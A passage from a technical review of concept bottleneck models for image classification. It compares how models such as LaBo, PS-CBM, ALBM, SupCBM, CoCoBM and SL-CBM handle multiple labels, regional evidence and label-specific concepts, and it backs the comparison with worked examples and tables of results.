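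Researchers disagree about whether this problem is inherent to models like CLIP or comes from how they are trained. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that no set of vectors can satisfy all the conditions it lists for an ideal CLIP, because some of those conditions force pictures with swapped properties to have the same vector. The probes show that CLIP's real vectors do differ, so the proof doesn't fully explain its failures. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) measured how far the text encoders of 18 models move a caption's vector when its properties are swapped. The distance was only 25% to 35% of the paper's theoretical maximum, so the paper attributes the problem to the training objective, which hardly rewards binding at web scale. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that similar models can learn binding that generalises if they are trained from scratch on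 synthetic scenes with enough variety.

### A separate yes or no for each label

With softmax, "tiger" and "horse" couldn't both be above 50%, so models for such pictures use a sigmoid for each label and add up a separate loss for each:

L = −Σ_j [y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j)],

where p_j is the probability of label j, and y_j is 1 if the label is true and 0 otherwise. For the tiger and the horse, two of the y_j are 1.

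Here an explanation should compare each label's score with a threshold, because the model didn't choose the tiger over the horse. If the model reports every label above 50%, the zebra's contributions have to add up to more than 7 to outweigh its constant. In the tiger-and-horse photograph they add up to 9, so the model reports a zebra too. With sigmoids, the size of each bar is also meaningful.

The labels no longer compete, but their weights still depend on which objects appear together in training. As with softmax, the slope of the loss for a weight is (p_j − y_j) s_k. For the zebra's "striped" weight, this is 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79 in the tiger-and-horse photograph, which pushes the weight down, and −0.12 × 0.9 = −0.11 in a photograph of a zebra alone, which pushes it up. One tiger-and-horse photograph therefore pushes the weight down about as much as seven ordinary zebra photographs push it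 up. If the training set has no tigers next to horses, nothing corrects the false zebra prediction.

Objects that usually appear together cause a different problem, because the features of one help to predict the other. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) studied this in ordinary networks trained to predict the 20 most common labels in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They used two methods that extract concepts after training. People appear in 91% of the photographs that contain a backpack, and many of the concepts extracted for "tennis racket" showed people.

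For each of two network types, Amjad and colleagues compared a well-trained version with a poor one. For the label "person", they measured the share of extracted concepts that showed something else, and how distinct the concepts were from each other, where 1 means completely distinct:

| Network | Wrong concepts | Distinctness | Confusion with other labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, well trained | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
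| ResNet50, poor | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, well trained | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The researchers conclude that more distinct concepts reduce confusion. The table doesn't establish this, because better training could improve all three numbers independently, and they decided which concepts counted as wrong. A result from a dataset for driverless trains is more convincing. A network labelled the pictures with 96% accuracy, but its concepts for "person" relied heavily on platforms and staircases, where the people in the training pictures usually stood.

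### Chest x-rays

Doctors expect to find several things wrong in one chest x-ray. In *C2A*, Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026) counted how often findings occur together in CheXpert, a collection of over 220,000 training x-rays. Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) appeared in 64% of the x-rays with consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, but in only 30% of those with an enlarged heart. A concept that shows only consolidation is therefore also evidence for atelectasis, and a linear layer will give it a positive weight for both labels.

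Their classifier has no named concepts, but it separates the two kinds of evidence. Each finding has its own map of the regions that matter for it, and its logit is the sum of two parts, one from those regions and one from the regions of other findings. A radiologist could see how much of an atelectasis prediction came from findings that usually accompany it. Adding the second part improved the average ranking score only slightly, from 0.889 to 0.895.

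Lin, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model*, tried to use the relations between concepts instead. Their model scores 1,024 concepts and connects them in a graph with the words of questions and answers about the image. A network then passes information along the connections, sending different inputs to different sub-networks. To compare it with six other concept bottleneck models, they replaced each model's softmax with one sigmoid per finding. They ran every model on a front and a side view, and kept the higher probability for each finding. The rivals included Sparse-CBM, which switches off most concepts, and a stochastic model, which treats the scores as random variables that can depend on each other. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect:

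| Model | MIMIC-CXR, ranking | MIMIC-CXR, F1 | CheXpert, ranking | CheXpert, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph-based model | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sparse-CBM | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Label-free | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Concept embedding | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Stochastic | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

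Without the questions, the graph network and the sub-networks, the model's ranking score on MIMIC-CXR fell to 0.69, below that of the label-free model. The gain in multi-label accuracy therefore comes from the part of the model that processes the concept scores. That part is no longer a linear layer, so nobody can split a finding's logit into one contribution per concept, which makes the prediction for any single label harder to explain.

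*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) presents a model small enough to read, with 11 concepts and six labels. A radiologist marked each pair of concept and label as strongly, weakly or not associated. "Pleural disease" is associated with five of the labels and "opacities" with three, so one concept score often has several possible causes.

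Their model, XpertCausal, reverses the usual direction and estimates how likely each disease is to produce each concept:

P(concept k present) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) Π_j (1 − η_jk).

The product runs over the diseases the patient has, η_jk is the strength with which disease j produces concept k, and λ_k covers all other causes. Training adjusts the strengths, but the strength stays at zero for any pair that the radiologist marked as unassociated. To read an x-ray, the model uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible combination of labels, given the concept scores.

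This lets one disease explain a concept that would otherwise be evidence for another. Suppose pneumonia and heart failure each occur in 20% of patients, independently of each other, and each produces opacities with a strength of 0.6, and λ is 0.1. Opacities alone raise the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 45%. If an enlarged heart then makes heart failure certain, the probability of pneumonia drops to 25%, because heart failure already explains the opacities. A linear layer can't do this, because "opacities" contributes the same amount to the pneumonia score whatever the other concept scores are.

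XpertCausal had a ranking score of 0.797. A version that learned all the associations without the radiologist's matrix got 0.763, and an earlier model that fed the same concept scores to a decision tree got 0.736. The version without the matrix also learned that a collapsed lung tends to produce an "unremarkable" x-ray, which makes no medical sense.

Rafferty and colleagues then checked whether the top concepts in each explanation appeared in the radiologist's written report. For one x-ray, the report mentioned a "hilar mass", a mass where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. XpertCausal listed "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", while the decision-tree model listed "mass" and "opacities". Across the test set, XpertCausal's first few concepts covered more of the report than the other models' first few, but with five concepts, the unguided version covered slightly more.

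The test is a useful check that the listed concepts are in the image. It is weaker evidence about individual labels, because radiologists report everything they see without saying which diagnosis each finding supports. The decision-tree model was also easy to beat, since it ranks concepts only by probability and would give the same list for every label. Radiologists haven't yet judged the explanations.

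### Scoring each region

The obvious remedy is to score each concept separately for each part of the picture instead of once for the whole. In the tiger-and-horse photograph, the tiger's region would score 0.9 for "striped" and 0.1 for "horse-shaped", and the horse's region would score 0.1 and 0.9. Applying the zebra's weights and constant to each region gives a zebra score of −2 for both. In the other photograph, the zebra's region gets +2 and the lion's gets −6.

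The model then has to combine the regions into one logit, and some ways of doing so undo the benefit:

| How the model combines the regions | Tiger and horse | Lion and zebra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score for each concept, then the label layer | +2 | +2 |
| Equal average of the regions' results | −2 | −2 |
| Highest result of any region | −2 | +2 |
| Weighted average, 90% on the zebra's best region | −2 | +1.2 |

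The equal average fails because the label layer is linear. If s_rk is the score of concept k in region r, and R is the number of regions, then

(1/R) Σ_r Σ_k w_jk s_rk = Σ_k w_jk [(1/R) Σ_r s_rk].

The bracket contains one number per concept, and it is the same for every label because averaging the evidence turns the regional scores back into a shared whole-image score. In the last row, the bracket depends on the label because the region weights do. Choosing regions for each label therefore gives each label its own concept scores, even though all labels share the scores within a region.

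*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) tested regional scores on pictures with several labels. The model finds objects with a detector, crops them, scores the whole picture and every crop on the same concepts, and merges the scores before a linear layer. The table gives average precision for two photograph collections and accuracy for COCOLogic, whose labels depend on combinations of objects, such as "pair of pets":

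| Model | PASCAL-VOC | COCO | COCOLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 82.4 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Whole image, more active concepts | 82.9 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| Objects, detector trained on COCO | 85.8 | 64.1 | 68.8 |
| Objects, general-purpose detector | 84.4 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the gain on COCOLogic needed a detector already trained on the objects that define its labels. Adding up the crops' scores or taking the highest generally worked better than keeping a separate list for each object, although the first two methods lose track of which object had which property. The crops probably helped mainly by revealing small objects, such as a fork on a table.

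In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) use the rule in the third row. They divide the image into square patches, apply the label layer to each, and keep the highest result for every label. One of their aims is to stop the model from giving "tusks" a high score just because it has recognised an elephant. But a square patch may contain stripes without enough of the animal to show its shape, so this rule works best when a patch covers a whole object.

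### How SL-CBM draws its maps

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, add a map for every concept and every label to a concept bottleneck model. The model works in five steps:

1. An image network, such as CLIP's, produces one vector for each patch and one for the whole image.
2. The model compares the whole-image vector with each concept's vector, which gives a list of similarities.
3. A linear layer, the same at every position, turns each patch vector into concept scores. This gives a map S_k(p) for each concept k, where p is the position.
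4. An attention step merges the maps and the similarities into one final score per concept.
5. A linear layer computes the logits from those scores. The map for label j is the weighted sum of the concept maps, S_j(p) = Σ_k w_jk S_k(p).

Training rewards correct labels and correct concepts, and penalises diffuse maps. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested the model on RIVAL-10, about 26,000 pictures of ten kinds of object in which people have outlined 18 attributes. They measured the overlap between each concept's map and its outline in two ways, dividing it by the area that either covers or by the area of the map alone:

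| Model | Labels right | Concepts right | Overlap / combined area | Overlap / map area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc model | 90.2% | 40.0% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS | 98.7% | 85.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 99.1% | 90.2% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

CSS is an earlier concept bottleneck model that also uses CLIP. SL-CBM's maps stay inside the outlines more often than those of CSS but cover less of the outlined area, so whether SL-CBM locates concepts better depends on the measure. The other two models don't produce maps. The researchers made maps for them with Grad-CAM, a separate method that estimates which regions influenced an output, so the comparison partly tests Grad-CAM.

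On the bird images, SL-CBM got 60.9% of the species and 83.7% of the concepts right, compared with 58.9% and 69.4% for the post-hoc model. When the researchers replaced each model's concept scores with the annotated values, SL-CBM's predictions improved, while those of the other two models got worse.

Both datasets have one label per picture, so these results don't test a picture with both a tiger and a horse. The design suggests that such a picture would still be a problem, because step 4 reduces each map to a single score that every label shares. With the invented weights, the zebra's map would show 5 on the tiger and 5 on the horse, where a real zebra would show 9. A careful reader could see from the map that no single animal has both properties, but the logit could still favour "zebra". The maps also don't add up exactly to the logit, because the attention step comes between them.

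### Adding up the evidence from segments

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, make the regions part of the sum. CLIP picks the concepts that best fit the image, Grounding DINO draws boxes around them, and a third network, SAM, traces the outline of what is in each box. The model scores every concept in every segment and applies the label layer to each segment separately. The logit of label j is

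z_j = Σ_r α_rj (Σ_k w_jk s_rk + b_j).

α_rj is the attention weight of segment r for label j, and each label's weights add up to 1 across the segments. This is the rule in the last row of the earlier table. Each concept k in segment r contributes α_rj w_jk s_rk to label j (omitting an optional correction for segment size), so a chart can show +3 for "striped" in the tiger's segment and 0 for "striped" in the horse's.

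To check that the segments matter, Eisenberg and colleagues kept only the most important segment of each bird photograph and ran the model again. The prediction stayed the same in 90.5% of cases, compared with 84.9% for the segment with the highest CLIP score and 68.2% for a random one. Ranking the segments by attention alone worked almost as well, so the test shows that the model finds the important regions, but not that it names the right concepts in them. When they compared the named concepts with CUB's attributes, the average precision was 18.4%, against 11.2% for random attributes.

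Choosing regions also helps when the background is misleading. Waterbirds is a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most water birds in the training images appear on water. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the model was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% when it gave all segments equal attention and 68.7% when it used the whole image as one segment.

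The model computes the attention from each segment's unnamed features, so information that no concept expresses can affect the label by changing which segments count. A version that computed the attention from the concept scores did equally well on Waterbirds, which suggests that designers can fix this weakness with little loss of performance. These tests, too, used one label per picture.

### Which object, but not which label

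Regional scores can show that the stripes belong to the tiger, but not why the model called the other animal a horse rather than a donkey. Within the horse's segment, the model scores both labels from the same concept scores. If the segment also gets the same attention for both labels, each concept's contributions to the two labels stay in the ratio of its weights. A chart can place "long face" on the right animal even if "long face" supports "donkey" more strongly than "horse".

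In x-rays, two findings may be in the same place. Collapsed lung tissue looks much like the consolidation beside it, so a map for each may highlight the same pale area. The reader then knows where the evidence is, but not why the model reported one finding, the other or both.

A correct region doesn't guarantee a correct concept score either. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) improves the outlines of concepts in ImageNet pictures, but warns that accurate outlines aren't enough to make a concept bottleneck model reliable. If a segment contains the whole horse, the network can still recognise the horse and infer its properties from that, as the bird networks did.

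## What changes when each label gets its own concepts or its own scores?

Scoring each region separately can show which object has the stripes, but all labels still share the same concept scores within a region. Several models reduce this sharing. The smallest change is to write separate concepts for each label, and the largest is to compute a separate score for every pair of concept and label.

### Concepts written for each label

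LaBo, the model with 10,000 bird concepts, departs least from ordinary sharing. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, wanted a bottleneck model that needs no human annotation. They collect 500 sentences about each label from GPT-3, split them into short phrases, and delete the label's name wherever it occurs. From these candidates they choose 50 phrases per label by adding, one at a time, the phrase that most increases

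F(C) = α Σ_{c in C} D(c) + β Σ_{c' in S} max_{c in C} sim(c', c).

S is the set of all candidates for the label, C is the set chosen so far, and sim is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of two phrases. The second sum rewards variety because it is high only if every candidate is similar to some phrase in C. D(c) rewards phrases that fit few labels. Yang and colleagues compute it by averaging the phrase's CLIP score over each label's training images, turning the averages into shares p that add up to 1, and taking Σ p log p. With two labels, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, while equal shares give −0.69, so the more selective phrase scores higher.

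But these concepts belong to a label only in that they were generated for it, as in the label-free model. Each phrase starts with a higher weight for its own species, although training can change that, and every species can use every score. LaBo's scores are therefore shared, and the ratios between labels are fixed, as in any other linear bottleneck.

The phrases are most useful when training images are scarce. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets:

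| Training images per label | LaBo | Linear classifier on CLIP's image vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

With all the images, choosing phrases at random from each label's candidates lowered accuracy by less than a point.

Yang and colleagues also asked people to check the most heavily weighted phrases. On average, a phrase described only 24% of the pictures of its own label, and people judged that it described 14% of the ten pictures CLIP ranked highest for it. Yang and colleagues call the concepts largely factual, which is hard to reconcile with these averages, although blurry pictures in some datasets lowered them. When phrases were selected at random, the 14% rose to 22.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection method favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to the right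 pictures.

### Merging concepts that behave alike

Separate lists repeat themselves, since "two wings" would appear for many birds. Zhao and colleagues reduce the repetition in their partially shared model, PS-CBM. They show GPT-4o a few pictures of each label, ask it for concepts, and process the combined list in four steps:

1. They average each concept's four highest CLIP scores on pictures of its label, and delete the concept if the average is below 0.20.
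2. For each remaining concept, they list its CLIP scores on all the training images. They then compute the cosine similarity between every two lists.
3. They find the concept with the most near-duplicates, keep it, delete the duplicates, and repeat this with the rest. The concept they keep takes over the labels of the ones they delete.
4. They keep at most K concepts per label that belong to that label alone.

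Two concepts count as duplicates only if their similarity is above a threshold of 0.9996 to 0.9999, depending on the dataset. The threshold needs to be this high because CLIP scores vary so little that almost any two lists of scores are similar. For example, the lists (0.20, 0.22, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.22, 0.20) rank three pictures in opposite orders but still have a similarity of 0.989.

On CIFAR-10, cars and trucks shared "headlights", deer and horses shared "hooves", and "beak" belonged only to birds. These assignments affect only how the training pictures are annotated. A picture counts as showing a concept if the concept belongs to the picture's label and the CLIP score is above 0.20.

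Zhao and colleagues compare models by Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA), the measure described earlier, which marks accuracy down as the vocabulary grows. These are the averages over 11 datasets with a small CLIP network:

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts | CEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PS-CBM | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2% | 732 | 57.0% |
| Label-free | 72.9% | 718 | 55.2% |
| LaBo | 72.8% | 7,900 | 51.6% |

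With a larger CLIP network, PS-CBM's accuracy lead over VLG-CBM shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0. On the bird images, PS-CBM's accuracy of 70.1% and CEA of 53.3% imply a vocabulary of about 500 concepts. A model with 5,000 concepts would need 75.8% accuracy to reach the same CEA. CEA counts the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show how many concepts someone has to read to understand a single label.

Zhao and colleagues also compared partial sharing with fully separate and fully shared concepts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Partial sharing had the best accuracy and CEA. Accuracy rose sharply when each label had one concept of its own instead of none, and levelled off after two. They conclude that a few label-specific concepts help separate similar labels.

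PS-CBM's improvement may also come from concepts that simply detect the label. A concept that belongs only to goldfinches can turn into a goldfinch detector, as happened in VLG-CBM. Replacing concepts with random phrases revealed the problem in VLG-CBM, and the same test on PS-CBM would show how much of its improvement depends on what the concepts mean.

### One description per attribute and label

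In PS-CBM, the linear layer can still give "jungle" a positive weight for "tiger". Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who raised this problem with shared concepts, prevent it in their Attribute-formed Language Bottleneck Model (ALBM) by computing each label's logit only from that label's own concepts.

They start from LaBo's phrases and have GPT-4o sort them into attributes, such as size or wing colour. GPT-4o then fills the gaps so that every label has one description for every attribute. The birds have 37 attributes and the pets have 12, including snout, ears and tail. The logit of label j is

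z_j = Σ_a w_ja s_ja,

where s_ja measures how well the photograph fits label j's description of attribute a. For wing colour, the description might be "black with white bars" for the goldfinch and "olive" for the yellow warbler. The two scores can rise and fall separately, so the ratio between the labels' wing contributions is no longer fixed. One can still subtract one contribution from the other, but the result compares how well the wings fit two different descriptions.

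Using the same attributes for every label lets the model classify labels it wasn't trained on. A language model writes the new label's descriptions, and the weights come from similar labels:

w_new = Σ_i q_i w_i.

The shares q_i add up to 1 and are larger for labels whose names are closer to the new label's name in CLIP's embedding space. Suppose the weight for wing colour is 2 for the goldfinch and 1 for the warbler, and the new label, siskin, has a share of 0.7 for the goldfinch and 0.3 for the warbler. The siskin's weight for wing colour is then 1.7. In a shared vocabulary, the weights would be for "black wings" instead, and averaging them would give the siskin its neighbours' colours.

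Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained on 16 pictures for each of some labels, then tested the model on those labels and on new ones:

| Dataset | Trained labels | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Pets | 79.2% | 61.1% |
| Flowers | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| Birds | 91.9% | 27.8% |

Transfer to new labels works well for food and everyday objects but badly for birds and flowers. CLIP recognised 60.1% of the new birds from their names alone. Over nine datasets, learning the weights raised accuracy by 19.8 points on the trained labels and by 2.3 points on the new ones, so most of what the weights capture is specific to the trained labels.

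The high accuracy on trained birds also needs explaining, because a linear classifier on CLIP's image vector reached only 86.4%. ALBM computes a separate image vector for each attribute, and it trains the wing-colour vector to match the correct species' description better than any other species' description. Any feature that helps identify the species can improve this match, even if it has nothing to do with wing colour. Because the vector can draw on the whole photograph, it could identify the bird from its head, which is how the networks audited by Saralajew and colleagues scored tails. A vector that measured wing colour should also work on unfamiliar birds. Weak descriptions may be part of the problem, though, because without any training ALBM's descriptions identified 25.0% of birds among all 200 species, while the species' names identified 63.4%.

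Removing "jungle" from the tiger's concepts doesn't stop the jungle from influencing the prediction either. A jungle background could raise the score for "orange coat with black stripes", and the bar chart would show this as evidence from the coat. With shared concepts, a long bar for "jungle" would at least have revealed the problem. Some of ALBM's descriptions also cover more than the object. One for baby back ribs mentions coleslaw and baked beans, and one for the Boeing 727-200 includes the words "Boeing 727". LaBo's phrases are worse in this respect. One of its top three for the black-footed albatross is "lays 4-5 eggs per clutch". A photograph of a flying bird can't show this, and albatrosses lay only one egg.

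SupCBM goes further by not learning any weights. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask GPT-4 for five visible parts of each label and six descriptions of each part. They record the answers in a fixed table, where I_kj is 1 if concept k belongs to label j and 0 otherwise. The logit is the sum of the label's own concept scores:

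z_j = Σ_k I_kj s_k.

Such a model is easy to read because each bar is a score. It identified 86.0% of the birds, compared with 83.8% for LaBo and 86.4% for a classifier without concepts. Sun and colleagues argue that it eliminates leakage because two labels can differ only through concepts they don't share. But training marks each picture only with concepts of its correct label, and also adjusts the scores to predict that label. The score for a concept that belongs only to goldfinches can therefore become a goldfinch detector, as in PS-CBM.

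To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts and checked how quickly accuracy fell, reasoning that a leaky model could still predict the label from the remaining concepts. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest. This shows that a few concepts carry most of its information about the label, but concepts that actually detected species, rather than the features they are named after, would produce the same result.

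### A new score for every pair

In SupCBM, two labels that share a concept also share its score. Jiang and colleagues remove this last form of sharing in their Conditional Concept Bottleneck Model (CoCoBM), which scores "yellow body" separately for the goldfinch, the warbler and each other label.

The score comes from CLIP, but the text includes the label's name:

p_k^j = [t_1] … [t_8] [name of label j] [concept k]

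s_k^j = v · T(p_k^j).

Here v is the image vector and T is CLIP's text encoder. The model learns the vectors t_1 to t_8 in place of ordinary words and uses the same ones in every text. For the goldfinch, CLIP compares the photograph with something like "goldfinch yellow body". The rest of the model is a linear layer with a sigmoid for each label.

A matrix blocks false pairs of concepts and labels, such as "red body" and crow. GPT-4o fills it in by judging whether each concept is a critical feature, occasionally present or unrelated for each label. If the concept is unrelated, the concept bottleneck model replaces its score for that label with min(s_k^j, 0), so a positive score becomes zero.

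GPT-4o also builds the vocabulary, in several rounds. After each round, the system trains CoCoBM on 16 pictures per label, examines the scores, and deletes concepts that are active for no label or that duplicate another concept. If a label has no active concepts, or the same ones as another label, GPT-4o generates more. On CIFAR-10, the process ended after four rounds with nine concepts for ten labels. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 72.7% with the initial vocabulary to 74.6% with the refined one.

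CoCoBM was on average 6.15 percentage points more accurate than LaBo over five datasets when LaBo had one concept per label, which gave the two models vocabularies of about the same size. CoCoBM was also 1.36 points more accurate than the label-free model, which used more concepts, but 3.45 points less accurate than a linear classifier on the image vector.

To measure interpretability, Jiang and colleagues take the concepts with positive scores for each predicted label and rank them by their average score over many photographs. They then ask GPT-4-turbo ten multiple-choice questions about each label. In five, it judges whether the concepts fit the facts about the label or are mostly irrelevant or contradictory, first for the strongest concept alone and then for longer lists. In the other five, it sees the concepts and picks which of five labels they describe, where some of the wrong labels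 have similar names or look similar. GPT-4-turbo answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts.

CoCoBM averaged 77.5%, about 30% better than a model based on Yan and colleagues' method with twice as many concepts as labels. But the result depended almost entirely on the matrix:

| Dataset | Accuracy with matrix | Accuracy without | Interpretability with matrix | Interpretability without |
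| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
| Flowers | 89.5% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 35.6% |
| Pets | 89.6% | 89.9% | 68.9% | 39.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% on two-option questions and 20% on five-option questions, or 35% overall. Without the matrix, CoCoBM scores barely above that, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is then only comparable to earlier models. Label-specific scoring made the model more accurate but didn't improve its explanations by the researchers' own measure.

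The good results with the matrix are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o removes the concepts it classifies as unrelated to a label, and then GPT-4-turbo, a closely related model, judges whether the remaining concepts fit that label. GPT-4-turbo isn't given the photographs, so a high score shows that the concepts are plausible for goldfinches in general, but not that they were visible in a particular picture or that CLIP scored them correctly.

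A model with shared scores could use the same matrix to set the crow's weight for "red body" to zero, much as Rafferty and colleagues did with the radiologist's table of diseases and findings. If this improved the explanations as much, there would be little reason to compute separate scores to improve them. Jiang and colleagues didn't include this comparison.

### How much the label's name contributes

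CoCoBM's accuracy may come largely from the label's name. Suppose, as a simplification, that CLIP's vector for "goldfinch yellow body" is the sum of a vector n_j for the name and a vector t_k for the concept. The logit is then

z_j = Σ_k w_jk v · (n_j + t_k) + b_j

= (Σ_k w_jk)(v · n_j) + Σ_k w_jk (v · t_k) + b_j.

The second sum is an ordinary bottleneck with shared scores. The term before it is the photograph's fit to the word "goldfinch" multiplied by the sum of the weights. With the goldfinch's earlier weights of 2, 2, −1 and 1, the name has a weight of 4. A bar chart wouldn't show the name's contribution as a separate bar, and half of it would appear under "yellow body". Real text encoders don't simply add vectors, so the split won't be this exact, but the name can still contribute to every bar.

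One of Jiang and colleagues' own comparisons supports this suspicion. When they trained CLIP with eight learned vectors and the label's name but no concepts, it was 2.44 points more accurate than CoCoBM.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested a similar question without training any weights. An earlier method compared each image with several texts, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the results. It did better than CLIP with the name alone, apparently because GPT-3's descriptions added useful information. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and with random characters. They also tried giving each label another label's descriptions:

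| Text | Birds | Average of eight datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name only | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Name and GPT-3 descriptions | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| Name and random words or characters | 52.4% | 58.6% |
| Name and another label's descriptions | 52.5% | 55.0% |

Random text helped as much as real descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to averaging, which makes the estimate for each name depend less on the wording of a single text. Descriptions of the wrong class did no harm on the birds but lowered accuracy elsewhere, particularly on satellite images, where it fell from 43.3% to 33.6%, so CLIP doesn't ignore descriptions completely. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random text did. Adding them to the random text improved accuracy further when the prompt also named a broad category, such as "food".

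*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of the descriptions' meaning from the effect of averaging by putting each label's name in only one text and leaving it out of the descriptions. For each photograph, the method takes the most likely labels and selects up to five descriptions that fit one of them better than the others. "Sailing through the air", unlike "is a seabird", can separate an albatross from a penguin. With this selection, accuracy on the birds was 53.8%, compared with 51.8% when each species kept the descriptions that a language model had written for it. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.6%. Well-chosen descriptions therefore add information, but not much compared with the name.

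These experiments don't settle the question for CoCoBM, which learns how much weight to give each text. A direct test would be to replace its concepts with random words while keeping the label names. If accuracy hardly changed, the meanings of the concepts in its explanations would contribute little to its accuracy.

### The same vocabulary, but more room

Comparing CoCoBM with LaBo at equal vocabulary size also favors CoCoBM, because a small vocabulary restricts a model much less when each label has its own scores. On CIFAR-100, the shared model computes every logit from about 100 scores, while CoCoBM has about 100 text vectors for each of the 100 labels, or 10,000 in all. CoCoBM's texts also contain the word that CLIP associates with pictures of the label. Its lead over LaBo fell from 6.15 points to 0.51 when LaBo had three concepts per label, possibly because more phrases let the shared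 scores carry more of the image vector.

A small vocabulary still makes CoCoBM's explanations shorter, but high accuracy with few concepts is weaker evidence that those concepts are enough to recognise the labels.

### Forty thousand scores

With 200 labels and 200 concepts, CoCoBM computes 40,000 scores per photograph instead of 200. After training, this takes little compute because the text vectors are fixed and each score is one dot product. Training takes more compute because every adjustment to the eight learned entries changes all 40,000 text vectors.

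The matrix is harder to scale because GPT-4o has to judge every pair of label and concept, which means a million questions for 1,000 labels and 1,000 concepts. Jiang and colleagues tried using CLIP to select which pairs to check, but the vocabulary then took so many more rounds to build that the total cost went up.

The scores are also harder to correct by hand. In the three-bird example, the user set "black wings" and then "cone-shaped beak" to 0, which changed the prediction from goldfinch to yellow warbler. Suppose each bird has its own scores, which happen to start at the same values, and the user corrects only those of the predicted label:

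| | Goldfinch logit | Warbler logit | Cardinal logit | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Goldfinch, 96% |
| Both corrections, shared scores | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.4 | Warbler, 70% |
| Both corrections, goldfinch's scores only | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Goldfinch, 70% |

In the last row, the goldfinch loses support but the warbler gains none, because the warbler's scores still describe black wings and a cone-shaped beak. Copying each correction to all the labels, as mentioned earlier, would fix this in CoCoBM. Corrections can't sensibly be copied in ALBM because the labels have different descriptions, so a user who sees olive wings would have to lower the goldfinch's wing score and raise the warbler's.

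### Shared scores with weights that change

An older design gets around the fixed ratio without giving each label its own scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the concept scores shared but let a second network compute the weights from the image:

z_j = Σ_k w_jk(x) s_k(x).

Yellow could have a weight of 3 for the goldfinch and 1 for the warbler in one photograph, and these weights could be reversed in another. The model could therefore distinguish bright yellow from olive yellow, as a birdwatcher does. A user could still correct a concept for all labels by changing one number.

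Without further restrictions, though, the concepts could become irrelevant. The second network could recognise the goldfinch by itself and choose whatever weights produce the right answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty for weights that change too quickly between similar images. With a single label, a single concept and an image described by one number x, the output is f(x) = w(x)s(x), and its slope is

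f′(x) = w(x)s′(x) + w′(x)s(x).

If the weight were constant, only the first term would remain. The penalty is |w′(x)s(x)|, the absolute difference between the actual slope and that term. Keeping the penalty small makes the model behave almost like an ordinary linear layer for images close to x.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on handwritten digits, standard data tables and criminal risk scores. The digit model learned its own concepts, which people had to interpret from example images. One seemed to stand for the diagonal strokes common in 7s. The penalty doesn't prevent every shortcut, because it only compares neighbouring images. A goldfinch and a crow look different enough for the network to give them very different weights, and a bar chart doesn't show why the weights differ.

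A recent successor limits the weights to a short list. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, train M linear layers on the same concept scores, and a selector assigns each image to one of them. In formula form, the prediction is

p(y | x) = Σ_m p(m | x) p(y | c, layer m),

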